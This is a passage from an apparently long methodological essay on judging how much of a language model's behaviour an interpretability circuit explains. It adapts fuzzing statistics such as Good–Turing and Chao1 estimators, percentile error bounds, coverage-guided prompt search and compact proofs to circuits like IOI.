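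The numerator counts the prompts that the researchers judged successful, a judgement they say is difficult to quantify. The denominator is the prompts they happened to try, which they don't describe as a random sample. So the figure doesn't mean that the method can explain a quarter of what people ask the model. The researchers also say that even for a successful prompt, the published account covers only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved.

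The reason a prompt fails to count can also be unclear. Lindsey and colleagues found signs that Claude had planned the rhyming word in advance in about half of the rhyming poems they examined. In the rest, the replacement model may have missed the relevant features, or Claude may not have planned. A low score could therefore reflect a limit of the tool or a real difference in how the original model handles those prompts.

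### Text in place of code

In a program, the code supplies the list of items that a test could reach. For the edge, family and distribution scores, a collection of text called the reference distribution has to supply it. A dense network has a fixed list of edges, but researchers need the reference distribution to determine which edges realistic prompts would use and which sentences belong to the behaviour they want to explain.

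This makes the choice of text much more important than the choice of test inputs is for the denominator of code coverage. In the invented example, the first researcher could compare the same prompts and the same circuit with three reference distributions. Suppose that in fiction, the four kinds of sentence in the earlier table have shares of 20, 10, 50 and 20 percent, because novels use more pronouns:

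| Reference distribution | Edge score | Family score | Distribution score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original template | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Giving sentences in news articles | 60% | 33% | 80% |
| Giving sentences in fiction | 60% | 33% | 30% |

The edge and family scores are the same for news and fiction because they count each item once, however common it is. The distribution score weights each kind of sentence by its frequency, which is necessary for measuring how often a circuit describes the model in use. But a circuit could miss a mechanism behind one sentence in a thousand and still get a distribution score of 99.9 percent, so someone looking for rare mechanisms may prefer to count each family once.

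The right distribution also depends on the claim. If a researcher only claims to explain sentences from one template, that template is a valid reference, and a score of 100 percent is correct but doesn't measure coverage of other wordings. If the claim is about how a model identifies recipients, the distribution should include a range of ways to describe giving. If it is about everything a component does, the distribution should resemble the model's training text, which is why OpenWebText suited the study of L10H7.

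Ordinary text isn't a neutral choice either, because most predictions in it are unrelated to any particular task. Testing an IOI circuit on all of OpenWebText would mainly show how the circuit handles other kinds of text. The researcher has to select the relevant predictions, and the selection rule becomes part of the task's definition. The induction study's token list is a good model in one respect, because it depends only on the text and not on whether the hypothesis succeeds. A researcher who removed sentences after seeing the circuit fail on them could raise the score to 100 percent without learning anything.

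A researcher who reports a score therefore needs to state where the text came from, how it was selected, which ablation was used, and what range counts as faithful. For the invented circuit, the researcher could report that it is faithful on 80 percent of giving sentences from news articles, and that it is faithful on all of those that name the giver but none of those that use a pronoun. This breakdown is more useful than the percentage because it identifies which prompts the researcher should add.

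## How many prompts are enough, and how should new ones be chosen?

A reference distribution such as "giving sentences in news articles" is usually too large to trace in full, so researchers have to work with a sample, which may miss some prompt families. Fuzzing has the same problem, because nobody knows how many paths a program's inputs can follow. Statistical methods from ecology can estimate how much a sample has missed.

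### Families seen exactly once

Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, compares a fuzzer to an ecologist catching insects in a rainforest. Each input is an insect, and the path it follows through the program is its species. If almost every species in the catch turned up many times, there are probably few left to find, but if many turned up only once, the ecologist has probably missed others.

The Good–Turing estimator, which I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed while breaking Enigma codes, makes this precise:

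chance that the next input is of a new kind ≈ (kinds seen exactly once) / (number of inputs)

To see why this works, suppose a researcher assigns each of 1,000 randomly chosen prompts to a family, then removes one prompt and checks whether its family still appears among the other 999. It does unless the removed prompt was the family's only member. If 12 families have exactly one prompt each, repeating this check for every prompt fails 12 times. So 1.2 percent of the prompts belong to a family that doesn't appear among the others, and the next prompt drawn the same way should belong to a new family about 1.2 percent of the time. The researcher can expect to trace about 83 more prompts before finding another family.

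The estimate depends on a small count. Another sample might easily have had 8 or 16 such families, which would give 0.8 or 1.6 percent. The estimate also doesn't show how many families are missing, since 12 unseen families that each account for 0.1 percent of prompts and 120 that each account for 0.01 percent would both total 1.2 percent.

To estimate the number of missing families, Böhme uses another formula from ecology, called Chao1. For large samples, it is approximately

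unseen kinds ≈ (kinds seen once)² / (2 × kinds seen twice)

With 12 families seen once and 6 seen twice, the estimate is 144/12 = 12 unseen families. If the researcher has found 40 families, the sample contains about 40/52, or 77 percent, of all families.

Böhme applied both formulas while AFL tested libjpeg-turbo, a library that reads images:

| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
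| Paths found | 4,944 | About 5,100 |
| Paths seen once | 447 | 95 |
| Paths seen twice | 70 | 42 |
| Chance that the next input finds a new path | 7 in a million | 0.8 in a million |
| Estimated share of paths found | 77.6% | 97.9% |

The estimates suggest continuing after 12 hours and probably stopping after 24. AFL's display showed the number of paths found but didn't estimate how many remained. It had last found a new path 18 minutes before the 12-hour point and 31 seconds before the 24-hour point, which would suggest the opposite.

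Estimates of the total can be too high or too low. The 12-hour figures give an estimate of about 6,370 paths, but after a week AFL had found 5,392 and the estimate had fallen to 5,408. For libxml2, a library that reads XML files, the average figures after 48 hours give an estimate of about 9,900 paths, but by 800 hours the fuzzer had found more than 10,800. Chao1 is designed to give a lower bound, and Böhme attributes the underestimate to many rare paths with very unequal frequencies. Prompt families could well have the same pattern.

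### How rare a mechanism matters?

The number of prompts a researcher needs depends on how rare a mechanism they want to find. If a mechanism handles a share q of prompts, the chance that n random prompts all miss it is (1 − q)ⁿ. For a mechanism that handles one prompt in 1,000, the chance that 1,000 random prompts all miss it is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 percent.

| Share of prompts that use the mechanism | Chance that 1,000 prompts miss it | Prompts needed for a 95% chance of including it |
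|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.004% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 29,956 |

If a mechanism is ten times rarer, a sample needs about ten times as many prompts to include it at least once. Even then, averaging can remove its edges from the circuit. A researcher might therefore use a large sample to look for families, then write more prompts for each rare family before searching for its circuit.

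### Counting new edges instead of new families

The Good–Turing formula needs a correction if one prompt can reach several new items at once, as it can with edges. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, point out that the formula then estimates the average number of new items per input, which can be much higher than the chance of finding any. In their hypothetical program, the hundredth run enters a rarely visited region and reaches more than a thousand new blocks. The estimate jumps from 0.04 to 10.21, though a probability can't exceed 1.

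Lee and Böhme instead count the inputs that reached at least one item no other input reached. Three of the hundred runs did so, which gives an estimate of 3 percent. On eight real programs, this method's typical error was a fifth of the Good–Turing estimator's.

Suppose 12 of 1,000 prompts use edges that no other prompt uses. One has 300 such edges and the other 11 have 10 each, for a total of 410. The original formula gives 0.41 new edges per prompt, while the corrected one gives a 1.2 percent chance that the next prompt uses any new edge.

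Neither formula works well with a noisy scoring method. In the earlier example, a method wrongly flags each of 30,000 irrelevant edges on one prompt in 1,000. About 11,000 of those edges would then appear exactly once in 1,000 prompts, so nearly every prompt would seem to reach something new. Fuzzers mostly avoid this problem because a program normally takes the same path every time it runs on the same input.

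Applying the estimator to families requires a rule for assigning new prompts without regrouping earlier ones. Clustering into a fixed number of groups doesn't work, because every new prompt has to join an existing group. A researcher could instead keep a representative circuit for each family and start a new family whenever a prompt's circuit doesn't overlap enough with any of the representatives. The estimate would still depend on the cut-off, because requiring more overlap creates more single-member families.

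### A bound on the circuit's error

A researcher who only wants to know how often a circuit goes badly wrong doesn't need families. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso prove a bound that works for any measure of error. It takes n independent samples, each consisting of a clean and a corrupted prompt, and uses the sorted errors to find an upper limit for a chosen percentile. Write the percentile as a fraction p (0.99 for the 99th) and choose a safety margin ε. The limit is the error at position ⌈(p + ε)n⌉, counting from the smallest, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The probability that it is at least as high as the true percentile is

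F(⌈(p + ε)n⌉ − 1; n, p)

where F(k; n, p) is the binomial probability of at most k successes in n tries, each with probability p. Here a "success" is a sample whose error falls below the true percentile.

With a margin of 0.005, 1,049 samples give 95 percent confidence in an upper limit on the 99th percentile of error. Since 0.995 × 1,049 is about 1,043.8, which is rounded up, the limit is the 1,044th smallest error, or the sixth largest. It is too low only if five or fewer samples come from the worst 1 percent of cases. The expected number is about 10.5, and the chance of five or fewer is just under 5 percent.

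| Percentile | Confidence | Margin | Independent samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95th | 95% | 0.04 | 59 |
| 95th | 95% | 0.01 | 1,282 |
| 99th | 95% | 0.005 | 1,049 |
| 99th | 99% | 0.005 | 1,736 |
| 99.9th | 99.9% | 0.0005 | 31,236 |

A wider margin needs fewer samples but gives a looser limit. With 59 samples and a margin of 0.04, for example, the limit is the largest error in the sample, which may be far above the true 95th percentile.

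Suppose the sixth largest of the 1,049 errors is a divergence of 2. The researcher can then say with 95 percent confidence that at most 1 percent of pairs drawn in the same way have a divergence above 2. This bound doesn't limit how large the divergence can be in those remaining pairs. In the million IOI pairs that kept the original pairing, the 99th percentile was 2.49, but one pair in 10,000 had a divergence above 5.34 and the largest was 8.83. The bound also doesn't show what the bad cases have in common. Finding a pattern required a closer look at the prompts, which suggested a problem with romantic objects.

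The samples must be independent, which the million freely formed prompt pairs were not, because each prompt appeared in many pairs. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest treating the pairs as only 1,000 independent samples, which gives about 93 percent confidence for the 99th percentile with the same margin. The test prompts must also be separate from the ones used to find the circuit, because a circuit chosen to do well on particular prompts will probably have lower errors on those prompts than on others.

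### More prompts from the same template

The Good–Turing estimate and the percentile bound apply only to the distribution that the researcher sampled. Böhme makes the same point about fuzzers, which can usually generate only some of the inputs a program accepts. He compares this to an ecologist's net, which may miss any species smaller than its mesh.

In the invented example about giving, a researcher who draws 1,000 prompts from the template "John gave a drink to" finds one family with 1,000 members. No family has exactly one member, so the estimated chance of finding a new family is zero. But 20 percent of the giving sentences in news articles use "he" instead of the giver's name, and these all belong to other families. Drawing a million more prompts from the template wouldn't change the estimate, and none of them would contain a pronoun.

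Sampling 1,000 giving sentences from the articles would almost certainly find all three families. The researcher would have to collect them carefully, because if many newspapers print the same agency report, its sentences will appear several times. A rare family could then look common, which would make the estimate too low.

Some researchers include equal numbers of prompts from each template, which makes rare wordings easier to study. The overall estimate then applies to that artificial mixture. To estimate how often ordinary text would produce a new family, researchers can calculate the rate for each wording separately and weight it by how common that wording is. The result still omits wordings that none of the templates cover.

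### When a fuzzer changes its own odds

A coverage-guided fuzzer also violates the assumption that every input comes from the same distribution. It keeps and mutates inputs that reach new code, which makes nearby code easier to reach. Researchers call the resulting error adaptive bias.

In the `FUZZ` example, a random guess has a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of reaching the main code, but a mutation of an input with three correct bytes has about a 1 in 1,024 chance. So the inputs tried before the fuzzer found those three bytes don't predict well what it will find afterwards.

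In one of Böhme's ten test runs on libjpeg-turbo, the number of paths seemed to level off at about 2,000, then rose suddenly to about 2,500 after roughly 65 hours. Böhme found that such errors generally shrank as a campaign went on, because a fuzzer that discovers less also changes its behaviour less.

*Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) later reported that estimators designed for unguided fuzzing substantially underestimate the risk of an undiscovered error in a guided campaign. An engineer who relies on them might stop the fuzzer when it needs to run orders of magnitude longer to reach the intended level of risk. The paper proposes new estimators that allow the chance of finding an error to rise over time.

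Another proposal is to wait until the number of items seen once equals the number seen twice, on the theory that feedback makes little difference by then. In *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*, Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026) plan to test this by comparing guided and unguided fuzzers and by using artificial programs with a known amount of reachable code. They note that adaptive bias might level off or even increase again during a campaign.

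Adaptive bias usually makes estimates of the remaining risk too low, while counting several new items from one input makes them too high. There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out.

### Searching for prompts that break a circuit

Random sampling is an inefficient way to find rare failures, so a researcher might instead search for prompts the way a fuzzer searches for inputs. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso propose a related idea for future work: building worst-case errors into circuit-finding algorithms. Ren and colleagues' coverage-guided text search is a partial precedent, but they looked for texts that made the model itself give a wrong answer. To test a circuit, a researcher would look for prompts on which the circuit and the model disagree, even if the model is right.

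Such a search could work like this:

1. Start with a few prompts from several templates.
2. Pick one and change it, for example by replacing the object, using a pronoun or adding a clause.
3. Discard the new prompt if it no longer has a clear right answer. Otherwise, write a matching corrupted prompt.
4. Measure how much the circuit's output differs from the model's, and estimate which edges matter.
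5. Keep the prompt if the circuit's error is higher than on any earlier prompt from the same family, or if the prompt seems to belong to a new family.

Circuit error is useful feedback because it can rise gradually. If changing "drink" to "ring" raises the error a little, the search can keep that prompt and try similar objects until it reaches "necklace". But if only one object causes a failure, there may be no intermediate steps, in which case the search will do no better than random guessing.

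A search that kept only the prompts with the highest errors could collect hundreds of similar prompts, such as sentences about kisses. Comparing errors within each family of prompts reduces this problem. Using Kullback–Leibler divergence as the error measure could lead the search towards prompts that affect the model's other predictions, while the change in logit difference is more specific to the choice between two names.

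Looking for new families can uncover a new mechanism even on prompts where the existing circuit happens to work. But this search is more vulnerable to noise, since any unusual attribution score could make a prompt look new. The researcher could reduce false discoveries by changing the names in the prompt and checking that the same edges still matter. A family that passes this check would still only be a candidate for a new mechanism.

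Step 3 is harder for prompts than in ordinary fuzzing. A program should handle any file without crashing, so even random bytes are a fair test, but a changed prompt must still be an example of the task. Adding a pronoun, for example, can make the answer ambiguous. The search could avoid many such problems by using only changes whose effect on the answer is known. For instance, swapping "Mary" and "John" throughout the prompt should change the answer from Mary to John.

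The search might also start producing sentences that nobody would write, just as raising neuron coverage tended to produce unnatural images. Rejecting text to which a language model assigns a very low probability would help, but a strict cutoff could exclude the rare wordings that the search is supposed to find.

Fuzzing is also faster. AFL ran about 1,500 inputs per second in Böhme's example, while each prompt in this search would need several runs of a language model. To save time, the researcher could measure the circuit's error on every prompt and estimate edge scores only for the more promising ones.

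The prompts that the search keeps can show that a failure exists, but not how common it is. The search chose them for being unusual, so applying the Good–Turing formula or the percentile bound to them would give misleading results. The researcher therefore needs both the search's prompts, to improve the circuit, and a fresh random sample from the reference distribution, to measure how well the improved circuit works.

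### Proofs about every input in a set

Some methods avoid sampling error by proving a result for every input in a defined set. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) studies small transformers that pick the largest number from a list. The simplest proof of a model's accuracy is to run it on every possible list. For lists of four numbers from 0 to 63, that would take 64⁴ runs, or about 16.8 million.

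An explanation of how the model works can shorten the proof. Suppose the model attends mainly to the largest number and copies it to the output. In a simplified proof, one could check that the larger number in each of the 64² = 4,096 possible pairs gets much more attention, and that the model copies each number correctly. If the margins are large enough, the model must be right on every list, including lists nobody tested.

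*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general method, in which a program called a verifier takes the model's weights and the explanation and returns a lower bound on accuracy. The bound is guaranteed even if the explanation is poor, but it may then be too low to be useful. Gross and colleagues found that the tightness of the bound could measure how faithful an explanation is.

The main obstacle is the parts of the model that the explanation leaves out. Suppose ten small leftover effects could each raise or lower the result by 0.1. If their directions are random, they mostly cancel and typically total about 0.3. But a proof has to allow for all ten acting in the same direction, for a total of 1.0. With more components, these allowances can overwhelm the result. Gross and colleagues suggest that future methods might estimate typical errors instead of assuming the worst case, which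 would give up the strict guarantee.

Their models had one attention layer and no MLP blocks, while GPT-2 small has twelve layers with both. They left larger models with MLP blocks and tasks more complex than picking a number for future work.

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses neural network verification tools to find circuits with provable guarantees over continuous ranges of inputs and of the values used to replace ablated components. The guarantee over replacement values is especially relevant to prompt sets, because an ordinary test checks only the values someone chose. The paper reports stronger guarantees than sampling gives, but exact verification can take exponentially longer as a network grows, which makes it hard to apply to large language models.

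A continuous range of inputs is also different from a range of wordings. If the range consists of small changes to the numbers that represent a prompt, most points in it won't correspond to any text, and a sentence with a different word order or length could lie well outside it.

For a single template on a small model, a researcher may be able to test every prompt instead of relying on a proof or a sample. The original IOI templates can generate roughly 26 million prompts, assuming ten places and ten objects. Running the circuit once on each would take about 26 times as many runs as one of the million-pair tests by uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso. This would find every failure in the set for the chosen corrupted prompts, but it would miss failures outside the set, such as any that occur only when the giver is called "he".
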